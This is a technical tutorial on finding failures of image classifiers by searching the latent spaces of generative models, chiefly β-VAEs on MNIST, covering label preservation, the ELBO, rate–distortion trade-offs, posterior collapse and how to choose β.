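# Finding failures of image classifiers with generative models of their inputs

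## Classifiers, test sets and generative models: what the method needs

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers usually judge it on a test set, labelled images that they kept out of training, and report its accuracy, the share of those images it labels correctly. Once in use, the classifier is given images that nobody collected. Software testers have therefore looked for ways to make new test images automatically. One way uses a generative model, a second neural network trained on example images to produce more of the same kind. The tester searches the images this model can produce for ones the classifier gets wrong.

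The simplest example is MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled from 0 to 9. It is old and easy to classify, but most of the field still starts with it. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on one branch of neural-network testing and found that 64 used MNIST.

### Every array gets a label

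A digit classifier takes an image as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, and returns ten probabilities, one per digit. The digit with the highest probability is the label. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are 256^784 possible lists, roughly 10^1888, and the classifier returns probabilities for every one of them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures that receives a photograph of a car still labels it as an animal.

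Nearly all of those 10^1888 arrays look like television static, so a search that may change any pixel in any way tends to end in static too. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such searches against good networks for MNIST and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found images that no person could recognise but that the networks labelled with up to 99.99% confidence. This defect matters if strangers can submit any image to the system. Such images are much less useful for learning which postcodes a sorting machine will misread, because a patch of noise has no correct digit.

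*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compared searching over pixels with searching over the inputs of a generative model. Both searches had a target for how unusual an image should be for the classifier, measured by comparing the activity of its neurons with their activity on the training images. A simple hill-climbing procedure changed one pixel or one model input at a time and kept each change that brought the image closer to the target. Both searches met the target about equally well, but the pixel search produced an image with no overall structure, while the search over model inputs produced one that looked like a digit. The images were judged by eye, on examples that the researchers chose to print, so they are better evidence for the general idea than for how often the method works.

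The images in a test set of handwritten digits are real, but there are few of them. MNIST's standard test set has 10,000 images, so a classifier that gets 99.5% of them right leaves fifty errors to study, about five per digit. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, so both sets lack any style of handwriting that the collectors missed.

A tester wants new images that people can still recognise. A *legitimate input* is an image that a person can confidently assign to one of the classifier's classes. Software-testing papers call this a valid input, and the definition is essentially Riccio and Tonella's. The image need not be realistic. A crudely edited picture of a dog may look obviously fake but still clearly show a dog. A *failure* is a legitimate input whose true label differs from the classifier's prediction.

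### Three ways to look for errors

The oldest approach alters the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, pastes small patches of random pixels onto an image, brightens or darkens it, or blacks out squares, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. If the change is small enough, a 4 is still a 4, so the altered image can keep its original label. But the search never gets far from the images it started with. Riccio and Tonella add that such corruptions seldom occur in the field unless the camera is broken, so they consider these tools more relevant to security testing than to ordinary quality control. Other tools rotate or blur the image or add fog, which is closer to real conditions, but somebody has to list the transformations in advance.

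A search limited to small changes can miss many of a classifier's failures. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) tested two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, meaning that a mathematical proof limits the damage small changes can do. For the stronger one, changes of at most 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could cause errors on no more than 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues then used a generative model to make 1,000 digits from scratch for each class, all of which this classifier mislabelled. Human labellers read 88.8% of them as the intended digit.

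The search kept only images that the classifier got wrong, and people accepted 88.8% of those, so the figure is not an error rate on ordinary handwriting. The proof remains correct, because it never covered digits made from scratch. The experiment shows that a classifier can be almost immune to small changes and still fail on many other images.

A second family of tools describes images by parameters that a person has chosen. DeepJanus converts a bitmap of a digit into a vector drawing, a curve with control points, then moves the points and turns the drawing back into pixels. If the points move only within sensible limits, the result still looks like a pen stroke, and the tester knows exactly what changed. Driving simulators similarly generate road scenes from chosen parameters. These tools all need a good parameter model, which is feasible to build for strokes but much harder for teddy bears.

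A generative model replaces the handmade description with one learned from data. It can produce images far from any in the dataset without anyone having to define a digit, but the quality of its output is limited by its training images and how well it was trained. This third family is younger than the others. Guo and colleagues, who searched the literature up to April 2025, still called it relatively underexplored, though they looked only at tools guided by coverage measures and so probably undercounted it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) divides the field into the same three families and says that work with diffusion models, the newest kind of generator, is only beginning.

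### Codes, priors and generators

The generative models in question are latent-variable models. They treat each image as the product of a hidden list of numbers, its *code*, usually written z. For a handwritten digit one can imagine a code that records which digit it is, how far it slants, how thick the pen was and how wide the loops are. Real codes are less tidy. Training finds the coordinates by itself, and a single coordinate may change slant and thickness together. (When each coordinate controls one such factor and leaves the others alone, the code is disentangled.)

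The *latent space* is the space of all codes. The *generator* is the network that turns a code into an image. The *prior* is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a standard normal, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean zero and standard deviation one. To make a new digit, one draws a code from the prior and runs the generator on it. Some models also have an *encoder*, a network that finds a code for a given image.

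A test search moves through the latent space. It starts from a *seed*, an image or code that the classifier handles correctly, changes the code slightly, runs the generator, and passes the new image to the classifier. In Kang and colleagues' model for MNIST, a code has 400 numbers and an image has 784 pixels, so the reduction in size is modest. The larger gain is that most codes near the prior's centre produce something like a digit, whereas almost no arrays of pixels do. A code far from the centre, or halfway between the codes of two different digits, can still produce a smudge. Testers therefore add a cut-off rule, and the images that a given model admits under that rule form the *accepted set*. This set approximates the legitimate inputs, but it can include smudges and omit good digits that the model cannot make.

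Three designs of generative model dominate this work.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a generator, called the decoder. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe them as two coupled models that support each other. The encoder maps a digit to a distribution over codes, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder is trained to rebuild the digit from one code drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes the distributions towards the prior, because otherwise a code drawn from the prior might land in a region where the decoder has had no training. The two aims compete, and the β-VAE adds a weight, β, that sets the strength of the second. The encoder is useful for testing because it gives the code of an actual test image, whose label somebody has already checked, and the search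 can start from that code.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder in its basic form. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones, while training the generator to make that task harder. The discriminator is used only during training; afterwards, one draws a code and runs the generator on it (Chen, 2026, *How Generative Models Generate*). GAN images tend to be sharper than those of a VAE, but Kingma and Welling note that GANs tend not to cover all of the data. If a GAN never produces a 7 with a crossbar, for example, a tester using it cannot find the classifier's failures on crossed sevens. Looking at the generated images will not reveal the gap, because each of them is a well-formed digit.

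A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise to an image in many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise in a given image. Generation starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, so one image takes many passes through the network. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this gives high-quality images, and they also class diffusion models as latent-variable models. The search can treat the starting noise as the code, which may be large. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, adapted Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text descriptions, to MNIST. Its code had 16,384 numbers, about twenty times the number of pixels in a digit. That is still low-dimensional compared with the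 images Stable Diffusion was built to make, which are far larger than MNIST's 28 by 28 pixels.

### Who says what a new image shows

In software testing, an oracle is a source of correct answers to check a program's output against. A test set's oracle is the labels people have given its images. Generated images raise the *oracle problem* because they come without labels, and using the classifier's own predictions as labels would be circular.

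Test generators handle the missing label by assuming one. If the search began with a real image of a 4, the tool labels every image generated from it as a 4. GANs and diffusion models start from random codes, but they often take the desired class, or a text prompt describing it, as an extra input, and the tool uses that class as the label. Another option is to run several classifiers on the same image and look for disagreement. If they disagree on a legitimate image, at least one must be wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

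The assumption that the new image keeps the seed's label is fairly safe for small pixel changes, but a modest step in latent space can redraw the digit. Suppose the seed is a 4 with an open top, and the classifier labels the new image 9. The new image might be a slanted, heavy 4 that anyone would read as a 4. In that case the label has survived, which testers call *label preservation*, and the tester has found a failure. Or the two upper strokes may have met, so that the image is now a valid 9 and the classifier is correct. Or the strokes may have broken into fragments that nobody would call a digit, in which case neither label is right. The search program can't distinguish these cases because it records only that the intended label is 4 and the prediction is 9. Until someone has looked at the image, it is only a *candidate failure*.

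The difference is large in practice. Maryam and colleagues ran a VAE-based search on MNIST from 99 seeds, and with the larger of their two step sizes all 99 ended in a misclassification. Two human assessors checked each image and agreed that 73 were digits. Only 36 still showed the seed's digit, so a little over a third of the reported errors were failures in the full sense. With steps a tenth of the size, the same search found only four misclassifications, of which two were judged to be digits, and both had kept their class. Two images are too few to estimate a rate, but the results already show a trade-off for the tester, since larger steps find many more misclassifications that then need checking.

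People are the usual last resort for labelling images, and their labels need checking too. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers, took the majority vote, and provided an "N/A" button for images that belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time. That is reassuring, but real MNIST digits are mostly easy to label. A search for failures tends to find odd digits near the border between two classes, and we should expect workers to agree less on those.

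### The order of work

The first step is to train the generative model, normally on the same images that trained the classifier. The second is to set the cut-off rule for the accepted set, preferably before the search, so that the results can't influence the choice. The search then collects candidate failures. The next step is to measure how often the search succeeded and the *coverage* of the test images, which is the share of the regions in a partition of the latent space that they reached. People then check whether the candidates are legitimate and have kept their labels. Finally, the developers look for what the confirmed failures have in common and retrain the classifier to repair it.

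An error at one step of this sequence affects the steps after it. If the generator cannot make crossed sevens, they remain untested even when its latent space is fully covered. Human checking is slow and costs money, so tools often report success rates before it happens. These rates count unchecked candidates. For the MNIST figures above, the rate would have been 99, compared with 36 after checking.

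## Training a variational autoencoder and choosing β

β sets how strongly the training objective penalises the encoder for producing codes that depart from the prior, so it largely determines which images a search with a VAE can reach. If β is too high, the code keeps too little information about each digit, and the decoder produces an average one. If β is too low, the decoder reconstructs real digits almost perfectly, but a code drawn from the prior may decode to a tangle of strokes.

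### The evidence lower bound

A VAE assigns a probability to every image x. The prior p(z) gives the probability of each code, the decoder gives p(x|z), a distribution over images for each code, and averaging over all codes gives

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

A good model gives the training images high probability, so the natural aim is to maximise log p(x). Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural-network decoder. Estimating it with random codes works badly too, because nearly all codes have practically no chance of producing a given 4. The encoder narrows the choice: for each image it gives q(z|x), a distribution over the codes that probably produced that image. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, start from an identity that holds for any encoder:

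log p(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

E_q is an average over codes drawn from q(z|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The last term compares the encoder's distribution with p(z|x), the exact distribution of codes given the image, which is as hard to compute as the integral. But it can't be negative, so the first two terms together never exceed log p(x). They are the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

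ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The second term charges the encoder for every departure from the prior. The β-VAE changes the price:

L_β(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

When β = 1, the objective is the ELBO. When β is above 1, it is still a lower bound on log p(x), but a looser one. When β is below 1, it may not be a lower bound.

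The KL term has a simple formula under the usual choice of encoder. For each latent coordinate j, the encoder outputs a mean m_j and a standard deviation s_j, and it treats the coordinates as independent (a "diagonal" Gaussian). Against a standard normal prior,

KL = ½ Σ_j (m_j² + s_j² − 1 − ln s_j²)

The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image contributes 0 nats and carries no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 contributes 3.8 nats. The formula's sign is worth checking before copying it, because some papers print the negative. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (Pastrana, 2022) prints the negative and calls it the divergence.

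*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes each latent coordinate as a noisy channel from encoder to decoder. The encoder can send more information through this channel by spreading the means of different images further apart or by reducing the noise, and either change raises the KL term.

The average over codes still needs a random draw, and training has to work out how a small change in the encoder's weights would affect the result. The standard solution moves the randomness outside the network. One draws ε_j from a standard normal and computes

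z_j = m_j + s_j ε_j

For a given ε_j, the code is now a smooth function of m_j and s_j. One training step takes a batch of images, runs the encoder, draws one ε per coordinate, runs the decoder, computes L_β and adjusts both networks to raise it. The random draws make training noisier. Lucas and colleagues compared training with sampled codes to training with the exact average on a linear model, where that average can be computed. Training with sampled codes converged more slowly and reached a slightly worse bound, 939.3 against 950.7.

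### Why a value of β means little by itself

With a Gaussian decoder, the network outputs a mean image D(z), and the model treats the real image as D(z) plus independent noise of variance σ² in each of the n pixels. Then

−log p(x|z) = ‖x − D(z)‖² / (2σ²) + (n/2) ln(2πσ²)

If σ² stays fixed, the last part is a constant that training can ignore. What remains to minimise is ‖x − D(z)‖² / (2σ²) + β KL. Dividing everything by β doesn't move the minimum, and it gives

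‖x − D(z)‖² / (2βσ²) + KL

This is the loss of a plain VAE whose decoder variance is βσ², so β and σ² act only through their product. Kim and Lee (2024) prove in *Beta-Sigma VAE* that the two models' gradients, which determine the adjustments at each training step, differ only by a constant factor. Changing the learning rate compensates for this factor.

Values of β from different papers are therefore comparable only when the likelihoods have the same scale. A program that minimises plain squared error plus β KL implicitly sets σ² to ½, while many public implementations set σ² to 1. With β = 4, βσ² is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Larger discrepancies are easy to produce by accident. Averaging the squared error over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, instead of summing it, has the same effect as multiplying β by 784. Storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 makes the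 same β 65,025 times weaker. Kim and Lee conclude that a study that reports β without the variance or the code is not reproducible, and that seems right. Many MNIST models avoid σ² by using a Bernoulli decoder, which treats each pixel as a coin toss between black and white, but their β has no exact counterpart in a Gaussian model.

When σ² is learned during training, choosing β is no longer equivalent to choosing σ², because the log σ² term in the likelihood is no longer constant. Kim and Lee set σ² to the decoder's squared error and keep β as a separate hyperparameter.

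### What the model drops: the linear case

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution has an exact formula, which shows which directions in image space a given β removes. A direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as the one that slants a digit, and its variance λ measures how much the training images differ along it. Lucas and colleagues show that a linear VAE trained with the ELBO finds the same directions as principal component analysis, a standard method that ranks independent directions by their variance.

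Take one direction, with x now the image's position along it, measured from the mean. For a plain VAE the best decoder is wz with w² = λ − σ². Because β and σ² act only through their product, the β-VAE's solution follows by putting t = βσ² in place of σ²:

w² = λ − t, encoder mean m = (w/λ) x, encoder variance s² = t/λ

The average squared error along this direction, its distortion, has one part from the imperfect mean and one from the encoder's noise:

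λ(1 − w²/λ)² + w²s² = t²/λ + (λ − t)t/λ = t

In the KL term, the average of m² over the images is w²/λ = 1 − t/λ. Adding s² = t/λ gives 1, which cancels the −1 and leaves −½ ln s² = ½ ln(λ/t). An encoded direction therefore contributes βσ² to the distortion and ½ ln(λ/βσ²) nats to the average KL term.

These results hold only when λ is larger than βσ², since w² can't be negative. Otherwise the best w is zero, so the code carries no information about the direction, the rate is zero nats, and the distortion is the whole variance λ.

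The threshold comes from a trade-off between the two terms of the loss. Reducing the error D along a direction by a small amount δ lowers the reconstruction term by δ/(2σ²) and raises the weighted KL term by βδ/(2D). These changes balance at D = βσ². If the direction's total variance is below βσ², encoding even a little information about it increases the loss.

Suppose the data vary in four directions, with variances 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.05, and σ² is 0.1.

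| β | Threshold βσ² | Variances of the directions kept | Total distortion | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4, 1, 0.25 | 0.35 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4, 1 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 3.30 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the three kept directions each contribute 0.1 to the distortion, and the lost one contributes its full variance of 0.05. Even the ordinary VAE drops this direction, and keeping it would require a β below 0.5. Raising β also increases the error in the directions the model keeps. At β = 20, the model still encodes the largest direction, but with an error of 2, which is half its variance.

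The dropped directions are the serious problem for testing. Suppose the direction with variance 0.25 corresponds to the length of the crossbar on a 7. At β = 4, the decoder gives every 7 a crossbar of average length. If the classifier fails only on 7s with long crossbars, no search in this latent space will find that failure.

The threshold depends on how much the pixels vary, which may have little to do with what the classifier uses. For example, the gap at the top of an open 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but the gap covers only a few pixels, so blurring it adds little to the squared error.

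Burgess and colleagues saw the same order of priorities in a nonlinear network. They used dSprites, a synthetic set of white shapes on a black background with known position, scale, shape and rotation. They gave a decoder these true factors through channels of limited capacity and raised the total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats, only the position was correct in the decoder's images. Scale appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position came first because misplacing a shape makes many pixels wrong. A classifier for this dataset would presumably have to identify the shape, which a generator limited to 7 nats could not reproduce.

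Pastrana's small MNIST study shows a similar loss with a full VAE of ten coordinates and a Bernoulli decoder. Reconstructions grew blurrier as β rose from 1, and at β = 20 the digits were unrecognizable. At β = 10, varying four of the ten coordinates had no visible effect on one example digit. When he also gave the encoder and decoder the digit's label, seven coordinates had no effect, and the other three controlled line weight, tilt and width. These three are convenient for a tester to control, but a search over them can't test other features of handwriting.

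### Rate, distortion and codes that no image uses

In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) name the two terms of the objective after quantities in data compression. The *rate* R is the average KL term, which is the number of nats used for a code. The *distortion* D is the average of −log p(x|z). For a Gaussian decoder, this is the squared error of the linear example divided by 2σ², plus a constant. A β-VAE minimises D + βR, so at the optimum one more nat of rate would lower the distortion by β nats. Each β gives a point on a rate–distortion curve, which can be traced by plotting D against R for many values of β.

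The ELBO is −(D + R), so it can't distinguish a model that uses its code heavily from one that ignores it. Alemi and colleagues trained one architecture on black-and-white MNIST at several values of β:

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Reconstructions | New digits from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | almost exact | very poor |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | keep the digit and its style | visibly degraded |
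| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | keep the class and stroke width | very good |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | unrelated to the input | good |

The last two models have nearly equal bounds, −80.3 and −80.6, but the model at β = 1.1 reconstructed an 8 as a 3. Its decoder was a PixelCNN++, a network that generates an image pixel by pixel and can produce good digits without a latent code. Searching this model's latent space would be pointless because the code doesn't affect the image. The abrupt change between β = 1.0 and 1.1 is largely due to this unusually powerful decoder, so these values don't indicate which β would suit a simpler VAE.

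The failure at β = 0.1 does not appear in the linear case, where the averages of m² and s² add up to exactly 1 in every coordinate, whatever β is. With Gaussian data, the distribution of encoded images therefore matches the prior exactly, and every code drawn from the prior falls in a region where the decoder was trained. Handwritten digits are not Gaussian but form clusters, and an encoder with little noise can leave wide gaps between them.

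Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole training set, the average of q(z|x) over all images. The rate then splits into two parts:

R = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The KL term, averaged over the data, is the sum of two parts. One is the mutual information I(x; z), which measures how much information the code contains about the image. The other is the mismatch between the distribution of encoded data and the prior. Since β multiplies the sum, raising it reduces the mismatch but also removes information about the image from the code.

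Alemi and colleagues' best model on MNIST implies that a digit contains at most about 80.2 nats of information. Their model at β = 0.1 used 156 nats per digit, so at least 75 of those nats must have come from this mismatch. With a gap that large, a random code almost never lands among the encoded digits. The mismatch was this large even though the prior was a flexible, learned distribution and not a standard normal.

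Kim and Lee found the same conflict on CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces. They scored generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares them with real images using the features of another trained network; lower is better. With learned decoder variance, FID fell from 90.8 at β = 1 to 73.7 at β = 10, then rose to 106.2 at β = 100. The likelihood of unseen images, however, was best at β = 1. On MNIST, FID was also best at β = 10, at 38.4, and rose to 332.8 at β = 100. The scores are poor by current standards because the networks were shallow, but each is a mean of five runs and the differences are large.

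None of these experiments used the images to test a classifier. Still, they suggest different choices for the two ways of starting a search.

A search from seeds favours a low β. The search starts from the seed's reconstruction, so the reconstruction has to keep the seed's details. If the seed is a crossed 7 and its reconstruction has no crossbar, the search starts from an uncrossed 7 instead. The decoder only has to work near the codes of real images, so gaps elsewhere in the latent space do little harm.

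β can also be too small, though. In the linear case the encoder's standard deviation is √(βσ²/λ). For a direction with variance 1 and σ² = 0.1, that is 0.63 at β = 4 and 0.1 at β = 0.1. A step of 0.5 stays within one standard deviation in the first model but covers five in the second, where it may leave the region the decoder was trained on. Step sizes should therefore scale with the encoder's standard deviations. Burgess and colleagues also found that weak pressure towards the prior can break up the latent space. On images of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, a VAE with β = 1 spread the two factors over four coordinates. In some parts of the latent space, a small change in the code made the blob jump, and some images contained two blobs. With β = 150 the model used two coordinates and the blob moved smoothly.

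A search that draws its starting codes from the prior needs nearly all of them to decode to something recognisable. This favours a higher β, but raising β also loses latent directions. One can instead keep β low and replace the prior with a distribution fitted to the encoded data. Alemi and colleagues tried this, but their result at β = 0.1 shows that the fitted distribution may still not match the encoded data.

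### Posterior collapse

A latent coordinate has collapsed when the encoder's distribution for it matches the prior for every image. The decoder then learns to ignore the coordinate. Researchers call this *posterior collapse* because the posterior is the distribution of codes given an image. Lucas and colleagues defined a coordinate as (ε, δ)-collapsed if its KL term is below ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, and used ε = δ = 0.01 for their main results.

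With 200 coordinates on MNIST, 89.9% collapsed when σ² was fixed at 10, 27.4% at σ² = 1, 3.3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. The threshold βσ² predicts this decline, since a smaller σ² has the same effect as a smaller β. The pixel values had been transformed first, so these variances don't carry over to ordinary pixels. On CelebA, the share that collapsed fell from 80.6% at σ² = 10 to 2.5% at 1, but rose to 32.7% at 0.1.

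Some collapse is optimal. Encoding a direction with too little variance adds more nats to the KL term than it saves in reconstruction, and an MNIST model with 200 coordinates has more than it needs. A model with fewer collapsed coordinates isn't always better. After adjusting σ² for each trained network, Lucas and colleagues got a better bound from the model with 27.4% collapse than from the ones with less.

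Training can also get stuck in a collapsed state. In one experiment where the models learned σ², those that started at σ² = 10 ended with 73.8% of their coordinates collapsed, while those that started at 0.001 ended with 27%. Both groups settled at a σ² between 1.2 and 1.4, and the more collapsed models had a slightly better bound, so a tester who watches only the training objective would not notice the difference.

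One popular remedy is to raise the weight of the KL term gradually from 0 to 1, so that the decoder learns to use the code before the term reaches full weight. Lucas and colleagues found that the coordinates typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed. Alemi and colleagues recommend keeping the final β below 1 when the decoder is powerful enough to do without a code, which restored good reconstructions in their experiments.

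### Setting the rate instead of β

A fixed β determines the rate only indirectly, and the result depends on the dataset, the architecture and the scale of the likelihood. Several methods let the user choose the rate. Burgess and colleagues replace the KL term with a penalty for missing a target C, and maximise

E_q[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" penalises the gap between the KL term and a target C, with a weight γ of 1,000 that keeps the two close. It raises C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites, or to 50 nats on CelebA. At first the code can hold only position, then scale as well, and so on, and each new factor tends to get its own coordinate. By eye, the reconstructions on a coloured version of dSprites were hard to tell from the originals. This *capacity schedule* ends with a looser limit on the code than a high fixed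 β imposes, so the reconstructions regain detail.

ControlVAE reaches a target rate by adjusting β itself during training. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *ControlVAE*, borrowed a method from industrial control. At step t they measure the error e(t), the target KL minus the actual KL, and set

β(t) = K_p / (1 + exp(e(t))) − K_i Σ e(j) + β_min

where the sum runs over all steps up to t. If the KL stays below its target, the errors are positive, β falls and the KL can grow. If it overshoots, β rises. The sum stops changing when the error reaches zero, which holds β at the value that worked. They used 0.01 for K_p and 0.001 or 0.0001 for K_i.

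On dSprites with a target of 18 nats, β started high and settled near 1.8. With a target of 16 nats, the model scored 0.563 on the mutual information gap, a measure of disentanglement, compared with 0.514 for the Burgess objective with a fixed weight of 100. It also had lower reconstruction error. The 0.049 difference in disentanglement is modest given that scores varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs.

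On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a target rate of 145 nats gave an FID of 122.4, while a plain VAE, which settled at 118 nats, scored 135.3. A higher rate therefore improved the new images here, whereas in Kim and Lee's experiment they improved with a higher β, which should lower the rate. Both results can be right if image quality peaks at a middle rate and the models started on opposite sides of it. Kim and Lee's models with fixed variance fit this explanation, since their FID on CelebA was best at β = 1 and worse at both 0.1 and 10.

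The ControlVAE paper also gives a rule for the target KL, which should exceed the plain VAE's KL by no more than 2 + 2√(2KL + 1). For a plain VAE with a KL of 118 nats, this allows an increase of about 33 nats. The derivation only puts an upper limit on how much the reconstruction can improve, so it rules out larger increases but doesn't guarantee that a smaller one helps.

*DynamicVAE* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) starts with a large β and lets it fall below 1 by the end of training. It smooths the measured KL and raises the KL target gradually, so that β never drops fast enough for the model to start encoding several factors at once. On dSprites with a target of 20 nats, the reconstruction error was about 11.8, comparable to a plain VAE's. A more robust version of the mutual information gap was 0.478, against 0.430 for ControlVAE at the same target, 0.476 for FactorVAE (which penalises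 dependence between coordinates) and 0.163 for a β-VAE with β fixed at 4.

The DynamicVAE paper showed on dSprites, a dataset with only five factors, that a model can have a disentangled code without a high final β. The paper claims to have removed the trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement, but the trade-off between rate and distortion remains, because a code of 20 nats can't hold 30 nats of detail. This second trade-off determines which failures a search can reach.

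### A procedure for choosing β

1. Fix the likelihood first and record it: the pixel scale, whether the loss sums or averages over pixels, and the value of σ² or the method for learning it. Without this record, β can't be carried over to another model.

2. Decide whether the search will start from seeds or from codes drawn from the prior.

3. Train models over a wide range of β, for instance from 0.01 to 10 in steps of about a factor of three. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Rate VAE*, found a way to cover that whole range in one run. They draw a new β at each training step and add a small network that rescales every layer according to β. This took 5,040 seconds, against 38,492 for eight separate β-VAEs.

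4. On images kept out of training, record the rate and the distortion separately, together with the number of collapsed coordinates. Print a sheet of reconstructions and a sheet of new images from the prior for each β.

5. Run the classifier on the held-out images and on their reconstructions, and look at every image where the prediction changes. Then do the same with rare styles that matter to the application, such as crossed sevens. If the crossbar disappears, β is too high, however good the average distortion looks.

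6. For a search from seeds, begin with the lowest β and raise it only until small steps around the seeds give clean images. For a search from the prior, raise β until the new images look about as good as the reconstructions, and stop there. If step 5 already fails at that β, a better decoder or a prior fitted to the codes will help more than further tuning.

7. Train the chosen model again from several random starts, because the number of collapsed coordinates can differ between runs.

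When β is too high, reconstructions of different 4s begin to look alike, and many latent coordinates have no visible effect. The coordinates that still have an effect may change the class instead of the style. In Pastrana's model at β = 10, moving one coordinate in one direction turned an 8 into a 6, and moving it in the other direction turned the 8 into a 3. Good images from the prior don't rule out a β that is too high, because a decoder that ignores its code can also produce them. A rate (the KL term) close to zero shows that the decoder is ignoring the code.

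When β is too low, the reconstructions are sharp but the new images are not recognisable. For a given coordinate j, the training-set averages of m_j² and s_j² may add up to a value far from 1, which is what the sum would be if the codes filled the prior. A sum of 1 does not prove a good fit, because separate clusters can have the right total variance and still leave gaps between them. Decoding the points halfway between pairs of seeds is a more direct check. If many of the decoded images show broken strokes or two overlapping digits, a search that crosses those regions will collect misclassified images that are not legitimate inputs.

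## Getting a disentangled latent space, and whether testing needs one

Raising β makes the images less detailed, but it often makes the latent coordinates easier to interpret, and many researchers use β-VAEs for that reason alone. A tester would like a coordinate that changes only a digit's slant, because sweeping it shows how far the digit can slant before the classifier misclassifies it. Such coordinates are hard to get reliably, and some search methods don't benefit from them.

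### One coordinate, one factor

A factor of variation is a property in which images differ, such as slant or line thickness. Let v_k(x) be the value of factor k in image x, and D(z) the image that the decoder makes from code z. A latent space is *disentangled* with respect to a list of factors if changing any one coordinate alone changes v_k(D(z)) for at most one factor k. A stricter definition also requires each factor to depend on only one coordinate, so two coordinates can't both affect slant.

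Trained models only roughly meet either version. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) require only that a coordinate be relatively insensitive to the other factors. They call even this definition simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors.

Statistical independence is a different property, which concerns how the codes of the training images are distributed. Suppose slant s and thickness t are independent standard normals, and a model uses the coordinates (s + t)/√2 and (t − s)/√2. These are also independent, but changing either one changes both slant and thickness. Conversely, if people who press hard also tend to slant their writing, slant and thickness coordinates will be correlated over the dataset even though each controls a single factor.

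Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, tested this second case on synthetic faces that differed only in two pose angles. In some settings they made certain poses up to four times as likely as others, so the angles were no longer independent. Their method could still separate the angles, but fewer training runs succeeded.

A coordinate also doesn't have to be disentangled for a person to name what it controls. In a model of CelebA's celebrity photographs, Chen and colleagues found a coordinate that controlled two easily named factors, glasses and moustaches, apparently one in each direction. Conversely, a disentangled coordinate could control a single measurable property of a pen stroke that has no name.

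### Three parts of the KL term

The average KL term, or rate, is the sum of the mutual information I(x; z) and the mismatch KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the training set. Chen and colleagues split the mismatch again. The prior's coordinates are independent, so p(z) is the product of the p(z_j), and

ln [q(z)/p(z)] = ln [q(z)/∏_j q(z_j)] + Σ_j ln [q(z_j)/p(z_j)]

Averaging over the codes gives

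R = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

The middle term is the *total correlation*, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. The last term compares each coordinate's marginal distribution with a standard normal.

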